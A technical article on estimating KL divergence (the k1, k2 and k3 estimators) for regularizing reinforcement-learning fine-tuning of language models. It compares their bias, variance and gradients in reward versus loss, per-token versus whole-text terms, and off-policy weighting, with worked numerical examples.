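Reinforcement learning often makes a policy more peaked than its reference, which is the unfavourable case for k3. If there are finitely many outputs and the policy gives each some probability, the variance of k3 is finite, but it can be very large. Suppose the only outputs are A and B, and the policy gives B a probability of one in a million while the reference gives each one half. The true divergence is 0.693. On almost every draw, k1 gives 0.693 and k3 gives 0.193. The other 0.5 in k3's expected value comes from B, which is drawn about once in a million samples and gives k3 a value of about 500,000.

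Amini and colleagues found something similar in a real language model. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, then estimated its divergence from the original using 4,000 outputs for each of 512 prompts. The table shows the mean estimate and its standard deviation across repetitions, averaged over prompts, when each estimate used one output or ten.

| Estimator | Mean estimate | Std. dev., one output | Std. dev., ten outputs |
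|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Control variate with estimated λ_best | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The outputs responsible were mostly negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the fine-tuned model rarely wrote. Estimating λ_best from 1,000 outputs removed the problem but gave no visible improvement over k1. When Var(ρ) is huge, λ_best is close to zero, so using it has almost no benefit.

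k3 is unbiased in theory, yet its mean here was 0.48 too low. Since k3 is k1 plus ρ − 1, and both used the same outputs, the sampled ratios must have averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. Amini and colleagues blame numerical instability in computing ρ − 1. Missing the rare outputs with the largest ratios would have the same effect, and it is hard to tell the two apart from the averages alone. Either way, comparing the average of ρ with 1 is a cheap check on k3 in practice, although an average near 1 doesn't prove that the sample includes enough rare outputs.

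These are divergences between distributions over whole texts. GRPO computes k3 separately for each token, where the ratios are usually much less extreme.

### Outputs that the policy never produces

If the policy gives some output zero probability and the reference does not, k3 is biased even with unlimited samples. The average of ρ under π is then the reference's total probability for the outputs that π can produce, which is less than 1. So k3 is too low by

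Σ π_ref(y), summed over outputs with π(y) = 0.

If the reference chooses A and B with equal probability and the policy always chooses A, the true divergence is 0.693. Every sample of k1 is 0.693, but every sample of k3 is 0.193. k3 is biased here because the policy does not cover every output of the reference. Amini and colleagues point out that this condition is separate from the one that makes the reverse KL divergence finite, that the reference must cover every output of the policy. k3 is a useful unbiased estimate only when both conditions hold, while k1 requires only the second.

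If a sampler discards unlikely tokens but the software takes log-probabilities from the full model, the outputs no longer come from the distribution that the formula assumes. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, k3 is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the user supplies as the sampling distribution. With other tokens, k3 estimates neither KL divergence, but it is still non-negative, so its sign does not reveal the error. In the two-output example, averaging k3 over outputs from the even reference instead of the policy gives 1.267, while the two KL divergences are 0.368 and 0.511.

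### Unnormalized KL divergence and entropy

The extra term in k3 also has a meaning of its own. KL divergence can come out negative if the weights it compares do not sum to one, so mathematicians add a correction for the difference in total weight. For a policy π and any positive weights m(y), the unnormalized KL divergence is

UKL(π‖m) = Σ_y π(y) log [π(y)/m(y)] + Σ_y [m(y) − π(y)].

Factoring π(y) out of each term leaves log[π(y)/m(y)] + m(y)/π(y) − 1, which is k3 with m in place of π_ref. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the average of k3 is exactly the unnormalized KL divergence. If m sums to one, the correction is zero and the two divergences are equal. If the weights in the example are 1 for each output instead of 0.5, k1 averages −0.325 and k3 averages 0.675.

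Each term is non-negative for a geometric reason. Amini and colleagues show that KL divergence is the gap between the negative entropy, a convex function of the policy, and its tangent plane at the reference. This gap, a Bregman divergence, equals the sum of π(y) × k3(y) over all outputs y.

Since entropy is log N minus the reverse KL divergence from a uniform reference over N outputs, each KL estimator also yields an entropy estimator. Subtracting k1 from log N gives −log π(y), the usual estimate. Subtracting k3 gives

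−log π(y) + 1 − 1/(Nπ(y)),

which is also unbiased if the policy can produce all N outputs. It can never exceed log N, the maximum entropy, but it can be negative. In the two-output example it is 0.550 for A and −1.697 for B, and averages the correct 0.325.

This version is a bad choice for text because k3 reduces noise only when the policy is close to the reference, and a useful language model is far from the uniform reference used here. A trained model's typical outputs are far more probable than 1/N, so the last term is almost zero and nearly every estimate is too high by 1. The outputs that would bring the average back down are so improbable that no batch will include them.

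### Rounding errors

k3 has its greatest statistical advantage when the two policies are very close, but rounding can then make all three estimators unreliable. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that ordinary computer arithmetic can lose the small differences on which they depend. Subtracting two separately rounded log-probabilities can erase the log-ratio. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers around 200 are about 0.000015 apart, so a smaller difference between two log-probabilities near −200 can vanish.

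k3 has an additional problem because it subtracts nearly equal numbers. If log ρ is 0.0001, the true value of k3 is 0.000000005. Rounding ρ to 32 bits can introduce an error of up to 0.00000006, twelve times as large, and can even make the result negative. With x = log ρ, Amos instead computes k3 near zero from the series

k3 = x²(½ + x/6 + x²/24 + …),

which avoids the subtraction. It cannot restore a difference that rounding has already removed from x.

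The k3 formula also helps when software computes the KL divergence exactly, by summing over every possible next token. Suppose a policy gives A probability 0.55 and B 0.45, and the reference gives each 0.5. The ordinary terms are 0.0524 and −0.0474, which nearly cancel to give 0.0050. Replacing them with π(y) × k3(y) gives 0.0024 and 0.0026, which do not cancel. Amos tested the arithmetic but not its effect on training, where the reward's gradient may well be much larger than these rounding errors.

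## k1, k2 and k3 as sources of the gradient

An unbiased estimator of the KL divergence can still give the wrong gradient for training the policy. k3 averages to the reverse KL divergence, but subtracting it from the reward can push the policy away from the reference, and differentiating it as a loss gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, that of the reverse KL divergence, even though k2 is a biased estimator of the divergence itself.

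An estimator whose value is unbiased can still give the wrong gradient, because using it in the reward gives only the score term of the gradient, and using it in the loss gives only the integrand term. If the value is unbiased for every policy, the two terms add up to the right gradient, but neither has to be right alone.

### The six cases

Write s for the score, ∇log π(y), and L for the log-ratio, log π(y) − log π_ref(y), so that ρ = e^(−L). The reference does not depend on θ, which means that ∇L = s and ∇ρ = −ρs. Differentiating the estimators then gives

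∇k1 = s,

∇k2 = L s,

∇k3 = (1 − ρ) s.

Each result is a coefficient times the score, so putting an estimator in the loss has the same effect as putting its coefficient in the reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) build their analysis on this conversion in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*. k1 in the loss is equivalent to a constant reward term of 1, k2 in the loss to k1 in the reward, and k3 in the loss to 1 − ρ in the reward.

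Most of the averages follow from earlier results. The score averages to zero, and L s averages to the gradient of the reverse KL divergence. For the terms with ρ, use π(y)ρ(y) = π_ref(y):

E_{y∼π}[ρ s] = Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = −∇KL(π_ref‖π).

With k3 in the loss, the gradient averages to that of the forward KL divergence. Using k3 = L + ρ − 1 in the reward instead gives the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL. Using k2 in the reward gives the average of ½L²s, which is not the gradient of either divergence.

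The table applies this to a policy that gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, with a reference that gives each probability 0.5. The average gradient is the difference between the coefficients for A and B, multiplied by p(1 − p) = 0.09. The last column shows the standard deviation of the gradient estimate from one output.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Coefficient for A | Coefficient for B | Value | Std. dev. |
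|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.198 | 0.417 |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.300 |
| k2 in the loss | Reverse KL | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.198 | 0.417 |
| k2 in the reward | Neither KL | 0.173 | 1.295 | −0.101 | 0.355 |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | 0.444 | −4 | 0.400 | 1.067 |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse minus forward KL | 0.143 | 2.391 | −0.202 | 0.650 |

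An optimizer reduces a penalty by moving θ against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the probability of A from 0.9 toward the reference's 0.5, and a negative gradient raises it above 0.9.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) measured the gradient bias of k1 and k3, both in the reward and in the loss, using a model small enough to compute exact gradients. The model generates strings of zeros and ones, and the chance of a one depends on how many ones came before. Across 200 trials of 1,000 strings each, only k1 in the reward had a consistently low gradient bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest. They tested only popular estimators with unbiased values, which excluded k2, the only one of the three that gives the reverse KL gradient in the loss.

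Published summaries can seem to contradict each other because they assume the estimator is used in different places. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* lists the gradient of k1 as biased, while Shah and colleagues list it as unbiased when k1 is in the reward. Both are correct, because *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* differentiates the estimator itself instead of putting it in the reward.

### Why k2 works in the loss

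Schulman chose the factor of one half in k2 so that k2 would match the KL divergence for nearby policies. The same factor makes the derivative of k2 with respect to log π(y) equal to the log-ratio, which is the coefficient that the reverse KL gradient requires. Using k2 in the loss therefore gives the same gradient as using k1 in the reward for every sampled output. Liu and colleagues present this equivalence as new, though Tang and Munos had already pointed out that differentiating k2 gives the same estimate as multiplying the gradient of log π(y) by the log-ratio, treated as a constant.

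Putting k1 in the reward is no longer interchangeable with putting k2 in the loss if the software rescales the rewards, as GRPO does by dividing them by their standard deviation within the group. GRPO then divides k1 along with the rest of the reward, but not k2, which is a separate term in the loss. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The standard deviation is 0.3, so the division makes the reward's gradient 3.3 times as large and leaves k2's gradient unchanged. Relative to the reward, the k2 penalty is then 30% as strong as it would be with the same β and no division.

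Putting k1 in the reward avoids that problem, but differences in the log-ratio between outputs then affect the standard deviation and therefore the weight of a correct answer. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* therefore recommends adding the KL term after the normalization.

k1 in the loss has a simple interpretation as well. With coefficient β, it changes each update exactly as subtracting β from every reward would, so it only shifts the baseline. Liu and colleagues call this the inverse of variance reduction, since it usually moves the baseline away from a useful value.

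### Penalties that push the policy away

k2 and k3 are smallest when the policy and the reference give an output the same probability, and they increase in both directions. That is sensible for a measure of distance but not for a penalty in the reward. The policy in the example produces B too rarely, and a correct penalty has to make B more attractive. k1 does this, since it is negative for B and subtracting it raises B's reward. k2 and k3 penalize B more than A, so the optimizer makes B rarer still.

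Near the reference, k3 in the reward has almost no effect. If the policy gives A probability 0.55, the average gradient is −0.0003, whereas the true reverse KL gradient is 0.0497. Early in training, a developer could therefore notice only that the penalty seems too weak.

The push away from the reference grows as the policy becomes more concentrated. At p = 0.99, the average gradient of k3 in the reward is −0.444. If A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the gradient of the expected reward is 0.0099. With β = 0.1, the penalty then pushes the policy toward always choosing A, and this push is more than four times as strong as the reward's.

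If the policy is instead even and the reference gives A probability 0.9, k3 in the reward produces a gradient with the correct sign. It moves the policy toward the reference, but with about a quarter of the correct strength. The sign is wrong when the policy is more concentrated than the reference, as tends to happen in reinforcement learning.

### Why k3 works at all in the loss

k3 is k1 plus the control variate ρ − 1. The gradient of k1 averages to zero, so all of the regularization from k3 in the loss comes from a term that Schulman added only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos call the effect "completely incidental".

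They show this by giving the control variate a coefficient λ. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, but its average gradient when used in the loss is λ times the forward KL gradient. The table gives this gradient for the two-output example.

| λ | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|
| −1 | −0.400 |
| 0 (k1) | 0 |
| 0.494 (lowest variance) | 0.198 |
| 1 (k3) | 0.400 |

The average of ρ − 1 is zero for every policy, but only when the outputs come from the same policy whose probabilities appear in ρ. Automatic differentiation changes the probabilities in ρ while the sampled outputs stay fixed, so the average changes and ρ − 1 has a nonzero gradient.

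At λ = 0.494, the gradient in the loss equals the true reverse KL gradient. The estimator then has the same value for A and B, so the score term is zero and the integrand term is the whole gradient. With more than two outputs, usually no single λ makes the estimator constant, and some of the gradient stays in the score term.

When the policy is close to the reference, using k3 in the loss gives nearly the correct gradient. Liu and colleagues describe its coefficient, 1 − ρ, as a first-order approximation to the correct one, −log ρ. At p = 0.55, k3's average gradient is 0.0500 and the correct one is 0.0497. Further from the reference, the two coefficients differ greatly, and not symmetrically.

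| Policy's probability relative to the reference's | k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| One tenth | −2.30 | −9 |
| One hundredth | −4.61 | −99 |

The coefficient of k3 never exceeds 1 when the policy produces an output too often, however large the excess, but it can become enormous when the policy produces an output too rarely. Liu and colleagues conclude that k3 in the loss regularizes too weakly in the first case and risks explosive updates in the second. They also note that the coefficient has the same variance as ρ, so the heavy tails that make k3 unreliable as a measurement also affect its gradient.

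The average gradient can therefore be misleading. Suppose the policy gives B a probability of one in a million. The forward KL gradient is then 0.5, while the reverse KL gradient is 0.000014. But nearly all of that 0.5 comes from samples of B, whose coefficient is about −500,000. Almost every batch lacks B and gives a tiny update, and the rare batch that contains B gives a huge one unless the software limits it.

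Such limits can remove the regularization. The code of verl, an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning, caps k3 at 10 for each token, and a capped value has zero gradient under automatic differentiation. k3 reaches 10 when ρ is about 13.6, which means the token is about 13.6 times as likely under the reference as under the policy. Above that ratio, k3 in the loss no longer pulls the policy back toward the reference, although the forward KL divergence pulls hardest on those tokens.

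### The optimum under a forward KL penalty

k3 in the loss moves the policy toward the optimum under a forward KL penalty, where the objective is

Σ_y π(y)R(y) − β KL(π_ref‖π).

Its first variation is R(y) + βρ(y). At the optimum this must be the same for every output that the reference can produce. Call the common value λ (a different λ from the control variate's coefficient). Solving R(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y) = λ gives

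π(y) = βπ_ref(y) / (λ − R(y)),

where λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B and an even reference, this condition becomes

λ² − (1 + β)λ + β/2 = 0.

At β = 0.1, the solution is λ = 1.0525, which gives B a probability of 0.05/1.0525 = 4.75%. The table shows how the gap between this optimum and the reverse KL optimum grows as the penalty weakens.

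| β | Probability of B, reverse KL | Probability of B, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.50% | 47.51% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 4.75% |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10^(−42)% | 0.50% |

As β falls, the probability of a worse output shrinks exponentially under the reverse penalty but only in proportion to β under the forward penalty. The decline is slower under the forward penalty because the divergence becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any output that the reference can produce.

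The difference also affects accuracy. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy fails 0.45% of the time under the reverse penalty and 9.9% of the time under the forward penalty. A developer could reduce β to compensate, but no choice of β makes the two penalties equivalent when outputs have many different rewards.

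Tang and Munos confirmed that k3 in the loss leads the policy toward a different optimum, using a test with 100 possible outputs. They gave the outputs random rewards, started the policy at the reference and trained it with a KL penalty. With the correct gradient, the policy ended closer to the reverse KL optimum as they increased the number of samples per update. With k3 in the loss, more samples eventually stopped reducing the policy's distance from that optimum but kept reducing its distance from the forward KL optimum.

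The cap in verl can prevent the policy from settling at the forward KL optimum. In the two-output example at β = 0.1, ρ for B is 10.5 at the optimum, so the cap does not apply. At β = 0.05, the uncapped optimum would leave B at 2.4%, but the KL term stops pushing B's probability up once it falls below about 3.7%. The reward then drives that probability toward zero.

### Bug or design

Tang and Munos regard k3 in the loss as "a *bug* rather than a design". They contrast this with Zhang and colleagues, who treat the direction of the divergence as one of several design choices in a training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues start from a chosen objective, with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty, and derive a loss with the same gradient. They do this for losses that the software differentiates in full and for losses with a constant coefficient on log π(y), and they prove the two versions have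 the same gradient.

There is a good case that GRPO's use of k3 is a mistake. According to Liu and colleagues, GRPO's developers justified k3 as an unbiased estimator. Its value is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL divergence, but that does not justify a forward KL penalty. Changing λ changes the strength of the regularization and can even reverse it, even though the estimate stays unbiased.

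A developer who wanted a forward KL penalty could also get one with less noise by sampling from the reference. The sampling distribution then doesn't depend on θ, so there is no score term, and differentiating an unbiased estimate gives an unbiased gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows this for the forward versions of k1 and k3, which swap the two policies in the ratio. In the two-output example, the forward version of k3 has a standard deviation of 0.32 for a gradient of 0.400, compared with 1.067 for ordinary k3 on the policy's own outputs. With the forward version of k1, the method is supervised training on text that the reference generated. Sampling from the reference requires extra outputs, but the reference is fixed, so a developer can generate them once and reuse them.

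The argument for deliberately using a forward KL penalty is that it is a legitimate objective in its own right. It keeps some probability on everything the reference can produce, which may be useful if the reward is unreliable or variety matters. In the mathematics tests of Zhang and colleagues, neither forward nor reverse KL was better on every benchmark. Liu and colleagues prefer k2 but accept that k3 might help in some settings because it restrains the policy less on outputs it already favours.

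The two positions are compatible, because k3 in the loss is a bug if the code is meant to penalize the reverse KL divergence but a valid, if noisy, way to penalize the forward KL. Zhang and colleagues also criticize GRPO's KL term, but because it lacks a weight for outputs sampled from an older policy.

### Using one estimator in both places

A developer can also keep both parts of the gradient by putting the same estimator in the reward and in the loss. Shah and colleagues point out that, in on-policy training, the two parts sum to the gradient of the estimator's average. For k1 and k3, that average is the reverse KL divergence, so the sum is the correct gradient. In the example, the reward and loss parts are 0.198 and 0 for k1, and −0.202 and 0.400 for k3, so both estimators give a total of 0.198.

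For k2, the sum is −0.101 + 0.198 = 0.097, because the average of k2 is not the KL divergence. The error can be worse than a factor of two. With an even reference, the average of k2 rises to 0.332 at p = 0.965 and then falls toward 0.240 as p approaches 1, so minimizing it beyond p = 0.965 pushes the policy away from the reference. Even when k2 is used only in the loss, where its gradient is right, a chart of its average can be misleading. As the policy moves back from p = 0.99 to p = 0.965, the average rises from 0.308 to 0.332 although the true divergence is falling.

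In code, multiplying an estimator by π(y)/sg(π(y)) puts it in both places at once. This factor always equals 1, but its gradient is the score, so the product rule supplies the missing term. For k3 the result is

k3 s + (1 − ρ) s = (L + ρ − 1 + 1 − ρ) s = L s.

k3's control variate cancels for every output, not just on average, which leaves the gradient of k2 in the loss. k1 gives (L + 1)s, which has the same average but different noise. The extra 1 reduces the noise at p = 0.9, but at p = 0.55 it raises the standard deviation from 0.007 to 0.490, about ten times the gradient. KL penalties usually operate near the reference, so k3 is the safer choice for this method.

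### A hybrid of k2 and k3

verl offers another way to combine k3's value with the right gradient, under the name "k3+". The formula is

k2 − sg(k2) + sg(k3).

The first two terms cancel in value, leaving k3. The software treats the second and third terms as constants when it differentiates, leaving the gradient of k2. In the two-output example, the hybrid's gradients are 0.059 for A and 1.448 for B, which average to the true gradient, 0.198. According to a comment in the code, the hybrid is used because k1 and k3 have the right expected value but the wrong expected gradient, while k2 has the right gradient.

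The hybrid trains the policy exactly as k2 in the loss would, because an optimizer uses only the gradient. Its reported divergence is unbiased, unlike k2's, but still has the heavy tails of k3. The cap on k3 also no longer affects training, since it changes only the reported value.

This works only in the loss. If k3+ is used in the reward, the software treats the whole expression as a constant, so the gradient of k2 disappears and the policy receives the same update as with k3, −0.202 in the example.

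## Token sequences and outputs from an older policy

The single-output results treat a complete text as one output with one log-probability. But training software usually handles text token by token and often trains on texts that an earlier version of the model generated. Either practice can change the gradient of a KL or entropy term, even if the formula for each token is correct.

### From texts to tokens

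Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio of the t-th token given the tokens before it, and s_t for that token's score. For a text of T tokens, the log-ratio and the score of the whole text are the sums

L = ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T and s = s_1 + … + s_T.

For a fixed prefix, meaning the tokens before position t, ℓ_t averages to the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Call this KL_t. Averaging over prefixes as well gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

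KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ KL_1 + … + KL_T ].

The prefixes come from the policy, so changing the parameters changes both the next-token divergences and the prefixes at which they occur. The gradient therefore has two parts:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ Σ_t ∇KL_t ] + E_{y∼π}[ Σ_t KL_t (s_1 + … + s_{t−1}) ].

Many implementations compute a penalty for each token and differentiate the penalties separately. Tang and Munos point out that this gives at best the first part of the gradient, because it ignores each token's effect on later ones.

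Suppose the first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5 under both the policy and the reference. After A, the policy and the reference are identical. After B, the policy always produces a token that has probability 1/e under the reference, so the divergence there is 1. The divergence between the two distributions over texts is therefore 0.5, and making A more likely would reduce it. If p is the policy's probability of A and θ is the corresponding logit, the gradient of this divergence with respect to θ is −p(1 − p) = −0.25. The gradient of a token-level loss with respect to θ is 0, because the first token's own divergence is already zero.

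With k3, the gradient of a token-level loss averages to the gradients of the forward next-token divergences at prefixes that the policy generated, so it does not give even the first part of the reverse KL gradient. The forward KL divergence between whole texts requires prefixes from the reference, so Tang and Munos conclude that the k3 gradient is not a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence.

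### Per-token entropy bonuses

Entropy splits into per-token terms in the same way. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, writes the entropy of a text as the expected sum of next-token entropies, with prefixes drawn from the policy. If a developer differentiates each next-token entropy while holding the prefixes fixed, the entropy bonus keeps individual token choices varied but does not steer the model toward prefixes that allow more variety later.

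Suppose nine equally likely texts begin with A and one begins with B. At p = 0.5, the gradient of the full entropy is 0.25 × log 9 = 0.549, while the gradient of the per-token bonus is again 0. If the continuations stay fixed, the full bonus raises p to 0.9, where all ten texts are equally likely and the entropy is 2.303. The per-token bonus leaves p at 0.5, where the entropy is 1.792.

Shen's own bonus is computed on prefixes from the older policy that generated the training texts. Those prefixes do not depend on the current parameters, so the bonus has no effect on which prefixes the model reaches. It also counts only the most probable tokens at each position, since a bonus over the whole vocabulary mostly encourages useless tokens. In a synthetic test with 100,000 possible actions, an ordinary entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were. The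 restricted bonus helped in those harder cases too.

Dividing by the length of the text also changes the objective. Fu and colleagues use the unnormalized log-probability of the whole text and note that normalizing by length would define a different functional. GRPO averages its KL terms over the tokens of each text. A token with a penalty of 1 then adds 0.1 to the average in a 10-token text but 0.01 in a 100-token text, so a model can reduce the penalty by writing more.

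### Estimating the full gradient

The simplest unbiased estimate of the full gradient is the single-output formula written out in tokens:

(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T)(s_1 + … + s_T).

In the example, a text that begins with A has a total log-ratio of 0, so its estimate for the first logit is 0. A text that begins with B has a total log-ratio of 1 and a first-token score of −0.5, so its estimate is −0.5. The average is −0.25, which is the correct value.

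Many of the products in this formula only add noise. Once the prefix is fixed, so are the log-ratios of all the tokens in it, while the next token's score still averages to zero. The product of a token's score with any earlier log-ratio therefore averages to zero, and we can drop it:

Σ_t (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) s_t.

For a text of 1,000 tokens, this leaves 500,500 of the original million products. The software can add up the log-ratios from the end of the text backwards instead of computing each product separately. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* adds this running total to each token's weight with no extra pass through either model.

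Tang and Munos's leave-one-out baseline, the average log-ratio of the other outputs in the batch, also works for whole texts. In the example, this baseline is close to 0.5 in a large batch. Subtracting exactly 0.5 gives (−0.5) × 0.5 for A and 0.5 × (−0.5) for B, so every text gives the correct −0.25. Tang and Munos found it hard to combine such a baseline with the running total, because a useful baseline for a token would have to predict the log-ratios that follow its particular prefix.

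k2 can supply the full gradient too, but only if the software adds up the log-ratios before squaring them:

½(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T)² has gradient (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T)(s_1 + … + s_T),

½(ℓ_1² + … + ℓ_T²) has gradient ℓ_1 s_1 + … + ℓ_T s_T.

The second line pairs each score only with its own log-ratio. It is unbiased for the token-level part of the gradient, but in the example it gives 0 for the first logit.

The current token and the later tokens place different demands on an estimator. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* derives the weight of each token's score for any penalty that is a smooth function of the token's ratio. With k3, and leaving out constants, the weight is

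ℓ_t + k3_{t+1} + … + k3_T,

where k3_j is the value of k3 for token j. A change to token t affects later penalties only by changing which prefixes occur, so all that matters about those penalties is their average value. Any unbiased estimate of the value will do there, including k1 and k3. For token t itself, the weight has to be the log-ratio.

### Computing each next-token divergence exactly

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, but summing over all possible next tokens is cheap. Amini and colleagues use this to reduce the noise in KL estimates. They sample a text as usual, then replace each ℓ_t with the exact KL_t at that prefix, so the estimate for one text is

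KL_1 + KL_2 + … + KL_T.

Statisticians call replacing a random quantity with its average given part of the sample Rao-Blackwellization. It leaves the estimate's mean unchanged and cannot increase its variance. The estimate is never negative, because each KL_t is a true divergence. It still varies because the prefixes are random. In the example, it is 0 for a text that begins with A and 1 for a text that begins with B.

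Computing the exact divergence adds little arithmetic. To generate a token, the model already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary from an internal vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and the divergence takes only a few more operations per vocabulary entry. Memory can be a bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a text of 1,000 tokens has 100 million next-token probabilities under each model, though the software can process them in pieces.

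In the film-review test described earlier, the standard deviation of a one-text estimate was 0.11 with this method and 0.16 with k1, so k1 would need about twice as many texts for the same precision.

Differentiating the exact divergences along a sampled text would still omit the effect on later tokens. The full estimator adds it back:

Σ_t [ ∇KL_t + KL_t (s_1 + … + s_{t−1}) ].

Amini and colleagues proved that the exact next-token estimator's expected squared error is never larger than that of the ordinary estimator, L s. They then trained GPT-2 on the film-review task five times with each estimator, and rewards and divergences varied much less between runs with the exact version. They also trained 18 models with each estimator at different penalty strengths and selected those that no other model beat on both reward and divergence. Of these, 76% had been trained with the exact version.

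In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) combine the sampled log-ratio for the current token with exact divergences for later tokens. They saw little benefit from this kind of noise reduction in small-scale training, and used the plain estimator in their experiments.

### Outputs from an older policy

Generating text is slow, so developers often produce a large batch and update the model several times before producing another. After the first update, the texts come from an older policy, π_old, rather than the current policy, π. The score of π averages to zero only over outputs from π, and most of the results for k1, k2 and k3 relied on this zero average.

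The effect on k1 in the loss is the easiest to see. On-policy, it only adds noise. Off-policy, its average gradient is

E_{y∼π_old}[ ∇log π(y) ] = −∇KL(π_old‖π).

Minimizing the loss therefore increases the divergence from the older policy. The reference does not appear in the formula, so the push away from the older policy does not depend on it. This push is zero at the first update and grows as the policy drifts.

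Importance weighting corrects the mismatch. Multiplying each output's term by w(y) = π(y)/π_old(y) turns an average over π_old into an average over π:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π_old}[ w(y) k1(y) ] = E_{y∼π_old}[ w(y) k3(y) ].

The second equality requires the policy to give nonzero probability to every output the reference can produce, a requirement k3 always has. Because the sampling distribution no longer depends on θ, differentiating either expression gives an unbiased gradient. The weight must be differentiated along with the estimator, because its derivative supplies the score term that would otherwise be missing. The factor π(y)/sg(π(y)) plays the same role in on-policy training.

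The table shows the average gradients for an example with two outputs. The policy gives output A a probability of 0.9, the older policy gave it 0.8, and the reference gives it 0.5. The true reverse KL gradient is 0.198.

| KL term in the loss | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| k1, no weight | −0.100 |
| k2, no weight | 0.337 |
| k3, no weight | 0.756 |
| k3, weight held constant | 0.400 |
| k1, differentiated weight | 0.198 |
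| k3, differentiated weight | 0.198 |

Holding the weight constant corrects the sampling but leaves k3 with the forward KL gradient, 0.400, as in on-policy training.

The original GRPO uses k3 with no weight. Zhang and colleagues identify this as an error, because GRPO samples its tokens from the older policy but weights only the reward part of the objective to account for that, not the KL part. Their correction multiplies each token's k3 by that token's weight, π(y_t)/π_old(y_t), where both probabilities are conditional on the prefix. The correction matters even at the first update, when the two policies are the same, because the weight then equals 1 but still has a gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calls this version K3++.

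Correcting each token's weight does not restore that token's effect on later tokens. In the example with A and B as first tokens, GRPO's corrected term still gives 0 for the first logit instead of −0.25. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* treats these as separate problems, one about which policy generated the tokens and the other about which objective the term estimates.

PPO implementations often use another form, in which the software multiplies the weight by the older policy's log-ratio, log π_old(y) − log π_ref(y). Amini and colleagues show that the average of this product is

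KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_old).

Its gradient is correct at the first update but becomes too weak or too strong as the policy moves. In the two-output example, the gradient is 0.125. PPO separately limits how far the policy can move from the older policy, which keeps the missing term small.

Amini and colleagues warn against replacing the older policy's log-ratios in this form with exact next-token divergences. The weight corrects the sampled tokens, but the exact divergence is already an average over the older policy's next tokens. At the first update, the gradient therefore includes only the effect on later tokens, which is the part usually omitted, and none of the ∇KL_t terms. For a one-token output, the divergence is a constant, so the penalty has no effect on average.

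### Why whole-text weights are noisy

An unbiased gradient of the divergence between whole texts requires weighting each text by the product of its token weights, so small differences between the two policies multiply. Suppose each token's weight averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of the others. The average squared weight is then 1.01 for one token and 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, for a text of 1,000 tokens. The text's weight still averages 1, but its standard deviation is about 145. About half of the texts would have weights below 0.007, and a few with very large weights would dominate the batch.

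Each token's log-ratio needs only the weight of the text up to and including that token, because the weights of the later tokens average to 1. This helps for tokens near the beginning of a text but not for those near the end.

Shah and colleagues note that, in practice, developers use token-level weights when the KL term is in the reward. Those weights are much less noisy, but they do not correct for the prefix having come from the older policy. Zhang and colleagues also clip the weights, with limits of 0.8 and 1.28 in their main experiments, and accept some bias in return for lower variance.

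### A squared penalty that needs no weights

A developer can avoid importance weights by using a different loss with the same optimum. At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, the adjusted reward R_β(y) = R(y) − βL(y) is constant, so it has zero variance over outputs from any policy. Tang and colleagues therefore minimize this variance over the sampled outputs, whichever policy generated them. They prove that the optimum of the original objective is the only minimum of this loss, provided the generating policy can produce the same outputs as the reference.

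Minimizing half this variance moves the parameters, up to a factor of β, in the direction

E_{y∼π_old}[ (R_β(y) − b) ∇log π(y) ],

where b is the average adjusted reward over outputs from the older policy. The part that contains L is the negative gradient of (β/2)L², a squared log-ratio penalty. On-policy, this is k2 in the loss, and the whole expression is the usual gradient of the regularized objective.

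Off-policy, the squared penalty does not give the KL gradient. In the table it gives 0.337 instead of 0.198. It works because the reward part has no weight either, and the two parts balance at the intended optimum. An exact KL gradient would not balance an unweighted reward. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, β is 1, and all outputs come from an even reference. With an average-reward baseline, the reward part pushes toward A with a strength of 0.25, whatever the current policy. The KL gradient never exceeds 0.224, so the policy moves toward always choosing A. With the squared penalty, the total is

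0.25 × (1 − log[p/(1 − p)]),

which is zero at p = 0.731, the correct optimum.

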